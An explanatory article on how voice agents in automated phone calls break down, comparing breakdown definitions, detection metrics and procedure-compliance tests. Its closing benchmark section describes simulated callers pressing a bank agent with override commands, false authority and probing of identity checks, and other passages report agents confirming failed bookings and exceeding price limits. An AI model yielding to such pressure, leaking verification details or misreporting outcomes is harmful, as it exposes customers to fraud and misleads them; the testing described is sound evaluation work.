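# Dialogue breakdown in automated phone calls: what counts as one and when a human must take over

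## How automated calls work and where people stand behind them

In an automated phone call, software called a voice agent holds one side of the conversation. It listens, speaks and carries out a task, such as checking what a patient's insurance covers, booking an appointment or replacing a bank card. The task usually follows a set procedure, whose written, ordered steps are called the standard operating procedure. Sometimes the conversation cannot go on properly without correction. Researchers call that point a dialogue breakdown, and companies that run automated calls keep people available to handle it.

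One of these companies is Infinitus, a healthcare business that started in 2019. Its agents phone health insurers in the United States to find out whether and on what terms a patient's plan pays for a drug. The drug maker Amgen (2025) uses an agent called Eva, which identifies itself to insurers as an automated system. Here the caller, meaning the person who speaks with the agent whichever side dialled, is an insurance employee.

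Infinitus wrote around 2024 that these calls can take an hour, and that the longest in one recent quarter lasted 3 hours and 15 minutes and had 306 turns, a turn being one uninterrupted contribution by either party. In *Multimodal Contextual Dialogue Breakdown Detection for Conversational AI Models* (2024), Infinitus researchers Miah, Schnaithmann and colleagues counted about 105 turns per call in 1,689 calls from August 2023. A person had to step into every one of those calls because the agent had strayed from the procedure, the caller had grown frustrated or the agent had made a critical mistake.

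Infinitus has a team of "AI trainers" who step in on its automated calls. Misti Smith, who leads some of them and used to work in medical billing, told Infinitus that they join a call with an insurer when the agent "raises a hand." Many calls run at the same time, so a trainer can't monitor them all. As Miah and colleagues point out, a trainer who joins a call far from the point where the trouble occurs can do little there, and another call may fail without help in the meantime.

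### One turn, from sound to speech

Many voice agents are chains of separate programs, which engineers call cascades. In *Latency, Speech Recognition and Turn-Taking in Voice Agents for Spanish Phone Negotiation*, Popoca Moran, de Avila-Armenta and colleagues (2026) timed two cascades and an agent of a different design as they negotiated freight rates in Spanish. A program played the trucking company's side from the same 47 recordings of one speaker, so the researchers knew exactly what that side said in each call and when it stopped speaking.

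A turn begins when sound arrives from the line. A small program, the voice activity detector, sorts it into speech and silence. The detector can classify a cough or a second voice in the room as the caller's speech, and a lost audio packet can remove a syllable.

Next the software has to decide whether the caller has finished, which is called end-of-turn detection. The oldest method is a silence timeout, which treats the turn as over if nobody has spoken for a fixed time. But people also pause mid-turn. *When Should a Voice Agent Speak?* (Bayrak, Korkmaz et al., 2026) examined 633 such pauses in six recorded Turkish video calls and found a median length of half a second. In its simulation, an agent had to wait 1.38 seconds after every finished turn to cut in on no more than one pause in ten. Some agents therefore also use a language model to judge whether the words so far make a complete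 utterance. In the simulation, this shortened the average wait by only about a tenth of a second at the same rate of interruption. The gain is small because speakers often complete a clause, pause, and then add to it, and the words alone cannot show that more is coming. The exact figures may not hold for telephone calls, but the trade-off between waiting and interrupting is the same. *Voice-Light* (2026) set three targets for end-of-turn detectors: cut in at no more than 5% of pauses, recognise at least 70% of finished turns before the timeout, and do so within 800 milliseconds in 95% of cases. None of the detectors it tested met all three.

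If the software ends the caller's turn too early, the agent talks over them. In one call that Miah and colleagues describe, an insurance employee read out the start of a reference number and paused, and the agent mistook the fragment for the whole number and asked its next question. If the software ends the turn too late, the caller hears nothing and wonders whether the line is dead.

While the end-of-turn detector is checking whether the speaker has finished, a speech recogniser is already turning the sound into text. Its quality is usually measured by the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words the speaker said. In the freight calls that rate was low for both cascades, 6.0% and 4.9%, but for sums of money the error was about 13% in both. In one recording the trucker said "eighteen thousand... no, eighteen thousand five hundred".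 The recogniser dropped the "five hundred" in 20 of 26 calls. Of the 12 replies that showed which figure the agent was using, 11 used 18,000. *Analyzing Error Propagation in Korean Spoken QA with ASR-LLM Cascades* (2026) also reports, for a different task, that an error that looks minor in a transcript can make the whole task fail.

The transcript then goes to a language model, along with the agent's instructions and the conversation so far. The model chooses what to say and which tool calls to make. A tool call is a request to another program to look up a record, check a price or make a booking. In the freight study, each one added about a second to the wait. The model has only the text, so a misheard figure looks like any other. The model can also make mistakes when the transcript is perfect. OpenAI's *Voice agent evaluation*, a guide for developers, gives the example of a restaurant reservation,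 where the agent might book the wrong day, book twice, or confirm the booking before it has gone through.

In their survey *Voice Agents*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) use the term "commitment boundary" for the moment when the software begins to rely on its interpretation of the caller's words. Before that point, the software can still freely change its interpretation when the caller adds a word, but afterwards the interpretation is in a database or an order and somebody has to undo it.

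Last, a speech synthesiser turns the reply into sound. Errors at this step are easy to overlook because the text of the reply may be fine even when the caller hears only part of it. In one freight call, the trucker had asked for 18,000 pesos. The agent began to say that it could raise its offer to sixteen thousand and something, but stopped when the trucker said "ok" over it, as people do to show that they are listening. The conversation log still held the agent's whole message, which ended by asking whether they had a deal. Because the "ok" came straight after that question in the log, the language model took it for a yes, and the agent registered an agreement at 16,500 and hung up. Such an "ok" closed a deal in 5 of the 30 calls in which the researchers had the trucker talk over one of the two cascades.

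The error a caller notices may look nothing like its cause. Among the breakdowns with the clearest causes in their test calls, Miah and colleagues counted 34 turns where the agent went silent, 31 where it skipped a required action and 23 where it interrupted. The silences could come from a late transcript or a wrong guess that the caller was still talking. A loud noise alone could garble the transcript, so that the agent misjudged what the caller meant and skipped a required action.

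### One model for the whole turn

The other way to build a voice agent is to train one model that takes in and produces sound. OpenAI's GPT-Live, the third agent in the freight study, works like this, though it hands tool calls to a separate language model. It can listen while it speaks. It got only 2.9% of the amounts wrong, and it used the corrected figure of 18,500 in all seven replies that showed a figure. It was hardly faster, though, with a median wait of 2.4 seconds against 2.6 and 3.1 for the cascades, and the difference from the faster cascade could be due to chance.

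Because GPT-Live talked while a tool was still running, in 61 of its 77 calls it offered the trucker some extra benefit that the tool had not recorded. The two cascades did so in 16 and 20 calls. In one call GPT-Live offered 24,000 pesos when the ceiling was 21,000. Popoca Moran and colleagues did not test these counts statistically, but the gap is wide.

It is not settled whether such models mishear less on real phone lines. The freight recordings were of one man speaking into a headset microphone with very little background noise. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (2026) compared speech models with cascades built on the same language models and found that the cascades did better in noise. One of the speech models, Ultravox, behaved almost exactly like its matching cascade, as if it were transcribing internally and then reasoning over the text. Speech models can also understand a request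 but get a detail wrong. In an example from *Robustness of Text-Only Adapted Speech LLMs for Spoken Semantic Parsing* (2026), the model correctly identified what the speaker wanted done but put "rock" where the speaker had said "rap".

For auditors, the more practical difference is in the records each design leaves. A cascade produces a transcript, a written reply and a list of tool calls, which an auditor can check to find the step that introduced an error. Xu and colleagues note that this is harder with an integrated model because its intermediate decisions are less visible.

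### Why the telephone is less forgiving than text chat

Someone typing to a chatbot can scroll up, reread the answer, correct a typo and paste in an account number, but a caller has to rely on memory. The chat window also shows when the program is busy, while a caller hears only silence. Research across ten languages, which Popoca Moran and colleagues cite, puts the most common gap between speakers in ordinary conversation at under 200 milliseconds. All three of their agents took more than ten times as long. An earlier study found that delays of more than four seconds spoiled people's experience of such agents. The three agents were still under that limit, but the slowest 5% of their replies exceeded it.

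The sound is also worse. The standard telephone format samples sound 8,000 times a second, which removes everything above 4,000 hertz, including much of the difference between an "f" and an "s". Traffic noise, other people's voices and dropped audio degrade it further.

These problems do the most damage to long strings of digits and letters. Context often helps correct a misheard word in a sentence, but it doesn't help with a misheard digit in a member number. A recogniser that gets 99% of digits right will still get a twelve-digit number wrong about 11% of the time. People also pause between groups of digits when they read such numbers aloud, and a silence timeout can cut them off during a pause.

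Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues (2026), in *τ-Voice*, compared text and voice agents on the same 278 customer-service tasks. The best text model completed 85%. Voice agents completed 31% to 51% with clean audio, and 26% to 38% when the simulated callers had varied accents, background noise and a habit of interrupting. In a typical failure, the agent misheard the customer's name, could not confirm their identity, and so could not complete the task. According to Sierra's *𝜏-voice*, a later post from the company behind the benchmark, the best voice agent reached 67% in April 2026, up from 30% in August 2025, which narrowed the gap with text considerably but did not close it.

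### Where the people are

Companies put people behind these calls in three ways, and Infinitus uses all of them.

In live supervision, the agent runs the call and a person can enter it at any moment. One supervisor usually covers several calls. According to *AI supervisor*, the product documentation of the online-shop software firm UltraCart, its system shows every live call in a single grid, and the supervisor can read the transcripts, send the agent private guidance or take over the call. When there are too many calls for anyone to follow, software has to point out the ones that need attention. Google Cloud's *Supervisor assist overview* describes a product of this kind. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examines a 2024 trial in which the online retailer Alibaba used a program to flag risky text chats. Each chat that the AI handled had a named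 worker responsible for it, and workers could also step in on their own judgement. An escalation is the decision to bring in a person, and the takeover is the moment when that person assumes control of the conversation.

With transfers, no person listens until the agent passes the call on. Infinitus added transfers for patients and healthcare providers in August 2026. When someone needs help outside the agent's scope, the agent connects them to a person or department that the client has chosen. Transfers require far fewer staff than live supervision, but they leave the decision to the agent, which may not detect that a transfer is needed if it has misunderstood the caller.

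Review happens after the call, too late to rescue the conversation, but it can still stop a wrong answer from reaching a clinic. Infinitus has quality staff who listen to fragments of calls and correct the information the agent recorded. It also sells software called Lens, which evaluates every conversation, whether led by an AI agent or a person, according to the company's *The AI-first hub*. Review can also find errors that a supervisor listening to the call would not notice. In an internal study, Infinitus called insurers twice about the same patients, and in 30% of the pairs the insurers' own staff gave different answers on at least one critical point.

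### Precision, recall and F1

A breakdown detector is a program that follows a live call and flags turns where a breakdown appears to have happened or to be coming. Suppose a detector flags ten turns in one morning. Staff check the recordings and find that seven were breakdowns and three were false alarms. They also find seven breakdowns that the detector missed, which makes fourteen in all.

Precision is the share of the flags that were right, here 7 out of 10, or 70%. Recall is the share of the breakdowns that the detector flagged, 7 out of 14, or 50%. F1 combines the two:

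F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.7 × 0.5 / (0.7 + 0.5) ≈ 0.58

F1 stays close to the lower of precision and recall, which is why it is used. In a call of 100 turns with one breakdown, a detector that flags every turn has a recall of 100% and a precision of 1%. The ordinary average of the two is 50.5%, but F1 is about 2%. Accuracy would not help either, because a detector that never flags anything is right about 99 of the 100 turns.

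F1 gives precision and recall equal weight, but the people who run the calls may not. A false alarm takes some of a trainer's time, perhaps while another call needs it, but a miss leaves a caller stuck with an agent that can no longer follow the conversation. End-of-turn detectors involve the same choice. *A Hierarchical End-of-Turn Model with Primary Speaker Segmentation for Real-Time Conversational AI* (2026) favours recall, on the grounds that missing the end of a turn does more harm than an occasional false detection. In that paper's tests, Smart Turn, a detector that leans towards precision, took a median of 900 milliseconds to recognise the end of a turn.

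## Choosing a definition of breakdown

Staff can sort a detector's flags into hits and false alarms only if they agree on what a breakdown is. Everyone roughly agrees that a conversation has broken down when it can't go on properly without correction. But a reader, the caller or a supervisor could be the one to judge that. Research groups have made different choices about who judges, so the same call can be a breakdown under one definition and a success under another.

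In calls that carry out a task, researchers mostly define a breakdown as a disruption to progress on the task. *Can LLMs identify and repair ruptures?* (2026), a study of conversations about mental health, gives the usual examples: the system misunderstands what the person wants, gives unhelpful information or stalls. But the best-known definition comes from casual chat, which has no task.

### Asking readers whether the conversation can continue

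In October 2015 a group of Japanese researchers ran a competition in which six teams built programs to spot bad replies by a chatbot. The organisers, Higashinaka, Funakoshi and colleagues, describe it in *The Dialogue Breakdown Detection Challenge* (2016). Their material was typed chat in Japanese. For each reply by the system, annotators picked one of three labels:

- *not a breakdown*: it is easy to continue the conversation;
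- *possible breakdown*: it is difficult to continue the conversation smoothly;
- *breakdown*: it is difficult to continue the conversation.

The labellers answered as if they were the person chatting. They did not have to predict whether the chat would collapse, which the organisers thought would be little better than guessing. In the organisers' example, the chatbot says it is nice to go shopping alone and later says it is fun to go shopping with somebody. The organisers call this only a likely breakdown because people disagree so much about such cases. Thirty members of the public labelled every reply in the test chats. Their agreement was 0.20, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Researchers who labelled an earlier set of chats reached 0.28, which is still low.

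To turn 30 annotators' labels into a yes or no, the organisers take the most common label and keep it if more than 50% of the annotators chose it. Otherwise the reply counts as not a breakdown. Suppose 13 annotators choose "breakdown", 9 choose "possible breakdown" and 8 choose "not a breakdown". "Breakdown" is the most common label, but only 43% chose it, so the reply counts as not a breakdown, even though 22 of the 30 annotators saw some difficulty.

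Later researchers often combine the votes for the two breakdown labels. Ghassel, Li and Zhu (2025), in *Detect, Explain, Escalate*, record a breakdown if the two labels together get at least half of the votes. In the example their share is 73%, so the same 30 opinions now count as a breakdown. Mayr, Schimpf and Bohné (2025), in *ChatChecker*, also combine the labels but require a majority, so the two rules differ only when the vote is tied.

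Merging "breakdown" and "possible breakdown" votes matters a lot more than how a tie is handled. In the competition's test chats, 30.2% of all votes were for "breakdown" and 32.5% for "possible breakdown", so merging them roughly doubles the votes that count toward a breakdown. Higashinaka and colleagues scored the competing programs both ways and left open which threshold is right. Anyone who quotes a result on this data needs to check which count it uses.

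This definition is useful for automated phone calls because annotators judge each reply separately, so an engineer can see where the agent contradicted itself or answered a question nobody asked. But the annotators only read text, so they can't notice that the agent waited four seconds or talked over the caller. They also have no written procedure to compare the chat with, so they have no reason to object when an agent skips a compulsory question and moves politely on to the next one.

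Mayr and colleagues dealt with part of this gap when they built a tool for testing chatbots, including ones that carry out tasks. The tool prompts a language model to find breakdowns using a list of error types. The list came from research on casual conversation, so they added nine types, including failing to perform the task, failing to update information, failing to ask for clarification, and mishandling a request outside the system's scope. The model still can't detect a skipped step unless it has information about the required steps.

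### Judging a call by how it ended

Terragni, Guedes and colleagues (2022), in *BETOLD*, did without annotators. They work at Telepathy Labs, a company in Zurich, and their data set consists of real phone calls in which people booked or cancelled a service appointment for a mobile phone. Software sorted the calls by their endings:

- the caller hung up after getting what they wanted;
- the agent decided to forward the call, for example because of a technical problem;
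- the caller asked for a human operator;
- the caller hung up in any other circumstances.

A call counts as a breakdown if it had either of the last two endings and reached at least the eighth turn. The researchers set this minimum because some people hang up as soon as they hear a machine, which the agent cannot prevent. The finished data set has 4,508 breakdowns and 9,016 successful calls. The researchers chose this one-to-two ratio, so it does not measure how often the service failed.

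This rule takes almost no effort to apply, even to a million calls, and it uses the behaviour of the caller, whose opinion matters most. It also works without the callers' words, which Terragni and colleagues withheld to protect privacy. They published only a code for what each speaker was doing, such as confirming or giving a name, and the type of any detail mentioned.

The rule's weakness is that people hang up for many reasons. The last group includes every call that fits nowhere else, so a caller whose doorbell rang is counted with one who gave up in disgust. The software can also mistake another remark for a request for an operator, while a furious caller who stays until the appointment is booked counts as a success. Terragni and colleagues acknowledge this noise. Two years later, in *Stupid robot, I want to speak to a human!*, Hernandez Caralt, Sekulić and colleagues (2024) at the same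 company decided that hang-ups and requests for an operator were too unreliable as signs of frustration. They had three experts label 555 calls by hand instead.

A call can also end pleasantly with the wrong result. *Automatically Training a Problematic Dialogue Predictor for a Spoken Dialogue System* (Walker, Langkilde-Geary and colleagues, 2011) used 4,692 calls to an experimental system that AT&T had tried out on its customers by 2000. A human agent monitored every call and took over if they saw a problem. The researchers counted a call as problematic if the caller hung up, the agent took over, or the system completed a task the caller had not asked for. For example, one caller wanted to know how much a bill was, but the system understood this as a request to bill a call to another number, asked for the details and put a call through.

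Of the 867 calls that the researchers set aside for testing, 285 were problematic, and in 108 of those the system had carried out the wrong task. A rule based on hang-ups and takeovers would have missed all 108, or 38% of the problematic calls. That share may be quite different now, because today's agents understand callers far better and the calls in that trial were very short. But such calls are still missed for the same reason. The caller doesn't notice the error during the call and the software doesn't detect it, so someone has to compare what the caller wanted with what the system did.

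A label for the whole call also doesn't show where the trouble was. In *When Evidence is Sparse*, Baidya, Liang and colleagues (2026) had three language models rate how relevant each turn of the failed BETOLD calls was to the failure. Only 5.4% of the turns got a high rating, and the first highly rated turn came, on average, 84% of the way through the call. BETOLD's typical call has ten turns, so that is about half a turn per call. Some of the failed calls probably had no highly rated turn, which would make sense if some callers left for reasons of their own.

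The outcome of a call is fairly loosely connected to the quality of its replies. A detector that Ghassel and colleagues trained on the competition's labels classified 67% of BETOLD calls correctly, the same as a program that always answers "no breakdown". The missing words must have made the task harder, so this isn't a clean comparison of the two definitions, but it's a good reason not to substitute one for the other.

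### Marking the turn where a person was needed

The Infinitus team had a different problem: it needed to know when to send a trainer into a call. Miah and colleagues therefore define a breakdown as a turn for which human intervention was required, on one of three grounds:

1. the agent departs from the standard operating procedure and takes the conversation down a wrong path;
2. the insurance employee who answered the agent's call becomes frustrated, for instance because the agent keeps making small mistakes or responds slowly;
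3. the agent makes a critical mistake, which may cause the call to fail immediately or later on.

The words "or later on" set this definition apart from the others. In one of the team's examples, the agent is asking about prior authorisation, the approval that an insurer may require before it pays for a drug. The insurance employee answers that there is "one in process". The agent then asks about the pending authorisation, when it should have asked whether there was also an active one that covered the drug. The employee had no reason to complain, and only a reader who knew what the clinic needed from the call could tell that it had gone wrong.

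However, this definition depends on people, who differ in how soon they step in. Walker and colleagues had the same difficulty in the AT&T trial, noting that one human agent might distrust the system and take over many calls, while another might let it try to recover. Supervisors also join calls before the automated agent has made a mistake. Infinitus describes sending trainers into "break-glass" moments, when the agent encounters an unusual case for the first time. Once the trainer has joined, nobody can tell whether the agent would have managed alone.

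All 1,689 calls in the Infinitus data set needed a person, so it leaves out calls that went well and calls that went wrong without a trainer noticing. It is suitable for training a detector to find the bad turn in a bad call, but it can't be used to estimate what proportion of calls break down.

It may also be unclear which turn to label as the breakdown. If the agent mishears a member number in turn 12, a trainer has no reason to step in until turn 15, when the insurer's employee can't find the patient. A company that uses this definition should decide in advance whether to label the turn that contains the mistake or the turn where it comes to light, because a detector trained on the labels will learn to recognise whichever one the company chooses.

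### Why grounds and causes need separate lists

Miah and colleagues also looked at what happened at the breakdown turns in their 170 test calls. Silence, skipped actions and interruptions were the three clearest causes and together account for 88 turns. The recall scores in the paper fit one breakdown turn per call, so these causes explain only about half of the breakdowns.

The causes in this list are different from the three grounds for intervention, although both lists have three entries and one entry is nearly the same. A cause is something the agent did or failed to do, while a ground is a reason why a company can't leave the call to the agent. Miah and colleagues give counts only for the causes, so the right-hand column of this table is an inference about which grounds each cause is likely to lead to.

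| What the agent did | Turns | Likely grounds for intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Went silent | 34 | Frustration, if the insurance employee has to wait or repeat an answer |
| Skipped a required or follow-up action | 31 | Departure from procedure; critical mistake, if the missing answer decides the outcome |
| Interrupted the user | 23 | Frustration; critical mistake, if the agent records half a number |

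Frustration can come from silence or from interruption, so a supervisor who writes down only "caller frustrated" doesn't tell the engineers what to repair. These causes don't always justify transferring the call to a person, since many callers will sit through a three-second silence without minding. The engineers eventually have to find what led to the silence or interruption, such as a late transcript or a noisy line.

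*When the Interviewer Is a Bot* (2026) separates the grounds for counting something as a breakdown from the causes of breakdowns in a study of 15 research interviews conducted by a voice bot. The researchers first flagged every point where the bot failed to get information that the interview outline called for, or where the participant's next turn showed confusion about what the system was doing. They then sorted the flags by cause. The bot asked several questions at once, so people answered only some of them. It paused for so long that people wondered whether it was still there. It cut people off, and in one session it ended the interview while the participant was still engaged.

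Silence and interruption appear in both studies, and the other two problems are new. The researchers observed their four problems in 15 sessions and don't claim that the list is complete. The Infinitus list has the same limit, so a company that copies either list into its review form should include an "other" field and read what people write there.

### One call under all three definitions

An invented example shows how much the definitions can differ. A bank uses a voice agent to replace lost cards. The agent must confirm the caller's identity, block the card, read out the latest payments and ask whether the caller made them, confirm the delivery address, and order a new card.

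A woman calls, and the agent asks how it can help (turn 1). She says she has lost her card (turn 2). The agent asks for her date of birth and then her postcode, and she gives them (turns 3 to 6). In turn 7 the agent asks why she is calling. She tells it again, a little puzzled (turn 8). In turn 9 the agent says it has blocked the card and asks whether to send the new one to her home address. She says yes (turn 10), the agent confirms the order (turn 11), and she thanks it and hangs up (turn 12).

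Annotators who read the transcript would object to turn 7, where the agent seems to have forgotten the start of the conversation. If 16 of 30 annotators chose "breakdown" and another 8 chose "possible breakdown", the turn would count as a breakdown whether or not the two labels were merged. Hardly anyone would mark turn 9, because it makes sense after turn 8.

Under BETOLD's rule there is no breakdown. The woman got her card and hung up.

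Under the Infinitus definition, the breakdown is in turn 9, because the agent never asked about the payments. If a thief has already used the card, the customer will find out when she reads her statement. Turn 7 doesn't count, because it was one small mistake and she took it calmly.

If her doorbell rings in turn 10 and she hangs up without replying, the call counts as a breakdown under BETOLD's rule because it ends late and without a result, even though the agent behaves exactly as before.

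In another version, the agent does read out the payments in turn 9. The caller doesn't recognise one and asks to speak to a person, and the agent transfers her because the bank requires staff to handle disputed payments. Under BETOLD's rule this is a breakdown too, although the bank wanted the transfer, but under the Infinitus definition it isn't.

| Version of the call | Annotators' vote | BETOLD's rule | Infinitus definition |
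|---|---|---|---|
| Agent skips the payments, caller gets her card | Breakdown in turn 7 | No breakdown | Breakdown in turn 9 |
| Agent skips the payments, doorbell rings | Breakdown in turn 7 | Breakdown somewhere in the call | Breakdown in turn 9 |
| Agent asks about the payments, caller wants a person | Breakdown in turn 7 | Breakdown somewhere in the call | No breakdown |

The last column assumes that someone was checking the call against the procedure at turn 9. A trainer who joined at turn 10 would hear a friendly caller confirm her address and would not know that a step was missing.

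### What each definition is good for

The annotators' vote is most useful before a call takes place. A company that has rewritten its agent's instructions can run the old and new versions through the same test conversations and have readers or a language model label the replies. It can do this without real callers and without waiting for an outcome.

The same labels suit a program that checks a reply before anyone hears it, because the competition's rules barred teams from using anything that came after the reply. Ghassel and colleagues propose such a system for chatbots, in which a small model reads each reply and passes doubtful ones to a larger model for rewriting. On the phone, this check would lengthen an already long wait.

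The vote is a poor signal for bringing in a person. It would bring a trainer into the bank call for turn 7, which the caller had already corrected herself, but not for turn 9.

BETOLD's rule is good for monitoring a large number of calls over time. If late hang-ups and requests for a person double in the week after an update, something is probably wrong, even though the individual labels are unreliable. The rule also gives reviewers an easy way to choose recordings. Its figures are comparable only between services that transfer calls for the same reasons, since a bank that sends every disputed payment to staff will look worse than one that lets the automated agent handle them. Reviewers should also listen to some of the calls it labels successful, because a caller can be satisfied with a wrong result.

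For a company that has to decide when a person should enter a live call, the Infinitus definition is the best of the three, because it concerns that decision directly and takes the procedure into account. It works better if reviewers record, for each breakdown, the turn with the mistake, the turn in which the trainer joined, the ground and the cause. Reviewers should also apply the same three grounds to a random sample of calls that nobody joined. Without that sample, the company knows only about the breakdowns its trainers caught.

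Some grounds are easier to apply than others. Two reviewers who have the written procedure should usually agree on whether the agent skipped a step. They will agree less often on whether a caller was frustrated, and they may not see that a mistake is critical unless they know what happens to the information after the call.

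## Recognising skipped steps and critical errors

The prior authorisation call from Infinitus illustrates why reviewers need the procedure in front of them. The agent asked an insurance employee about prior authorisation for a patient's drug, and the employee said there was "one in process". The agent went on to its next question about that pending request. But a patient with a request in process may also have an earlier authorisation that is still valid, and Miah and colleagues point out that the agent should have asked whether an active one covered the drug. If one did, the clinic might have been able to start treatment straight away, but without the question it may wait for a decision it doesn't need. Miah and colleagues use the call as an example of an agent that appears to be doing everything right but has missed an action, which can make the call fail later.

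### Turning each step into a test

To check a call against its procedure, a reviewer needs the transcript and a log of the agent's tool calls, including the data it sent and the results it got back. For each step, the reviewer asks whether the agent did it, in the right order and with the right data, and whether what it told the caller matches the log. *MTVA-Bench* (Mishra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) scores simulated calls in much the same way. It also tests for things the agent must not do, which account for 377 of its 2,249 checks on actions.

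The invented bank from the previous section had five steps for replacing a lost card. As tests, they look like this:

| Step | What the transcript should contain | What the log should contain |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm the caller's identity | The caller gives her date of birth and postcode before the agent mentions the account | A lookup with the same details, and a match |
| Block the card | The agent says the card is blocked | A successful block on the right card before the agent says so |
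| Check recent payments | The agent reads out the payments and the caller says whether she made them | A request for the payments before the order for a new card |
| Confirm the address | The agent reads out the address and the caller agrees | The same address on the order |
| Order the card | The agent says a new card is coming | One successful order, after all the other steps |

The caller who got her card without hearing about her payments was satisfied, but her call fails the payments test in both columns.

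Steps that apply only under some condition need more care. *Think Before You Act* (2026) describes software that uses a language model to turn a company's policy into questions about a text conversation. One troubleshooting step was to switch on roaming, which a customer who isn't travelling doesn't need. The model tended to write this as "roaming is on, or the user is not travelling", so the software could treat the step as settled when nobody had asked about travel. The developers added an instruction that a condition nobody has discussed is not ruled out, and the checklist then included a separate step for asking about it. The prior authorisation call has the same problem, because "one in process" leaves open whether there is also an active authorisation. The test for that step therefore needs three possible results: there is one, there isn't one, or the agent never asked.

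Testers must also decide how strict to be about the order of steps. Balaji, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond IVR*, draw each procedure as a graph whose arrows show which steps may follow which. In their loan example, the agent verifies the applicant's identity, checks their credit and finances, assesses the risk and then makes a decision. An agent that approves the loan without assessing the risk gives the applicant what they wanted but exposes the lender to legal and financial risk. Balaji and colleagues therefore give a conversation a score of zero if any tool call is missing, extra or out of order. This catches the skipped assessment, but it also fails an agent that looks up the same record twice. Mishra and colleagues accept any route that reaches the right result and follows the rules along the way. This suits real calls better, because callers volunteer information early and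 change their minds. A company can then insist on a fixed order only where the order matters, such as confirming identity before discussing an account.

The log matters most for checking data, because the transcript can contain the correct value even when the request doesn't. When Balaji and colleagues read low-scoring conversations, they found agents that had copied an example value from a tool's description instead of using what the customer said. For instance, if a customer gave a credit score of 720, the agent could enter 700 in the request.

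Software can run only some of these tests. *Following the Flow the Law Requires* (Pornpichitsuwan, Pachtrachai and Kraisingkorn, 2026) describes an agent that phones people in Thailand about debts. Thai law forbids a collector to reveal a debt to anyone but the debtor, so the agent breaks the law if it mentions the debt before confirming who it is talking to. The researchers put each creditor's procedure into a single machine-readable document and used it to generate both the agent's instructions and the tests. In a typical procedure, software could check only 8 of the 35 rules. The other 27 were written in ordinary prose, and somebody would have to judge whether the agent had followed them.

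Using one document for both the agent's instructions and the tests also has a drawback. When the researchers audited the document, they found 11 defects, three of which their tests could not have revealed because the same errors were in both the instructions and the tests. Somebody should therefore compare the tests with the original law or contract as well as with the agent's instructions.

### Why a fluent call hides the mistake

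Holding a sensible conversation and following a procedure are partly separate abilities. Pornpichitsuwan and colleagues tested a small language model on 43 simulated calls, 37 of them about debts. Some checks covered the conversation, such as whether the model recorded what the customer had told it, and others covered the procedure, such as whether it took the required actions. Before any special training, the model passed 97% to 100% of the conversation checks but only 67% to 71% of the procedure checks. It filed the call under the correct outcome code in just 22 of the 43 calls. The model could speak only sentences that the company had approved, so a listener would have heard nothing improper despite these errors.

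After training on hundreds of other procedures, the model passed 93% to 100% of the procedure checks. Without any such training, a model three times its size passed every check in 37 of the 43 calls, compared with 15 for the small one, so part of the gap comes from using a small model. The simulated customers followed fixed scripts, and real ones would probably be harder to handle.

Reaching the right result doesn't guarantee that the agent kept to the rules either. *EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues, 2026) ran 12 voice agents through 213 scenarios, five times each. It compared the final database with the correct one, and a language model judged separately whether the agent had stuck to its instructions, the policy and the facts it had looked up. GPT-Realtime-1.5 got the database right in 74% of calls, the highest share of any agent, but scored only 0.36 out of 1 for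 sticking to its instructions and the facts. An agent built around GPT-5.4 got the database right in 61% of calls and scored 0.75. The judge is fairly trustworthy here, since it agreed with human linguists at least as well as they agreed with each other.

Mishra and colleagues describe a call to a courier company in which a caller wants to move a delivery date. The agent chooses the right operation but sends a tracking number with one wrong digit, before the caller has agreed to the new date. The courier's system returns an error, but the agent tells the caller that everything is confirmed. A test that checks only which operation the agent chose would pass this call. Of the seven models they studied, six scored within 6.4 points of one another on choosing the right operation, but those six differed by up to 24.4 points in overall score. Most of the difference came from wrong data, wrong order,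 broken rules and what the models said around their tool calls.

Pleasant conversation can also mislead the person or program that reviews the call. Mishra and colleagues warn that when one judge assesses everything together, a fluent transcript influences its verdict on the actions. They have a program check the tool calls, a language model check whether the scenario's rules were followed, and another language model rate the conversation without knowing the task. The language models must cite the exact message behind each judgement. A company with human reviewers can do something similar by having them mark the log before they read or listen to the conversation.

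### VAmoS Bench: 3,300 calls to a fictional bank

In *VAmoS Bench*, Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues (2026) judged speech and actions together on a larger scale. They work at Veris AI, which makes the platform that ran the simulations. In late July 2026 they tested 11 voice agents, each playing Riley, who handles lost and stolen cards for a fictional bank. Riley can look up a customer, find a card, change its status, request a replacement and update a delivery.

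The test used 100 scenarios, each with its own customer records and a simulated caller who spoke aloud, had a private goal and could argue if refused. In 32 of them, the caller pressed the agent to break a rule. Each agent went through every scenario three times, for 3,300 calls across all agents. The researchers wrote down in advance what the agent must or must not do in each scenario. A language model then read the transcript and the log of tool calls and results, and passed the call only if the agent met every condition.

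The 11 agents passed 63.1% of the calls. The best, built with the open-source framework Pipecat, passed 71.0%, and the worst passed 43.0%. Connection problems explain few of the failures, because 98.3% of the calls connected. Every agent did worst in scenarios that needed several dependent actions. Overall, the agents passed 52.2% of these calls, compared with 65.8% of the simple calls and 73.4% of the calls in which the caller applied pressure.

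That last figure is surprisingly good, but it combines very different results. Every scenario produced 33 calls, three for each agent:

| What the caller did | Calls passed, out of 33 |
|---|---|
| Invoked a branch manager to get round the identity check | 33 |
| Used a bank employee's authority as pressure | 32 |
| Spoke commands meant to override the agent's instructions | 32 |
| Claimed to have passed the identity check already | 29 |
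| Tried to find out which detail was wrong | 13 |
| Tried to get a name or address out of the agent | 11 |
| Failed the identity check repeatedly | 11 |
| Grew impatient and tried to skip the offer of a freeze | 13 |
| Demanded a replacement without a freeze | 1 |

To identify themselves, callers must give their name, the last four digits of a card, and either a phone number or an address. Riley can open the account to compare the answers but must reveal nothing until they match. The agents were good at refusing to act for callers who failed, but they often told them which detail was wrong. A thief who learns that the phone number doesn't match can ring back and try the address instead. A check of the database would not reveal this error, because the agent changed nothing.

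When a lost or stolen card is still active, Riley must offer to freeze it before ordering a replacement, because whoever has the old card could otherwise keep using it. The agents followed this rule in 1 of 33 calls when the caller demanded a replacement without the freeze, and in 13 when the caller was just impatient. They gave in far more readily to ordinary customers in a hurry than to callers trying to trick them.

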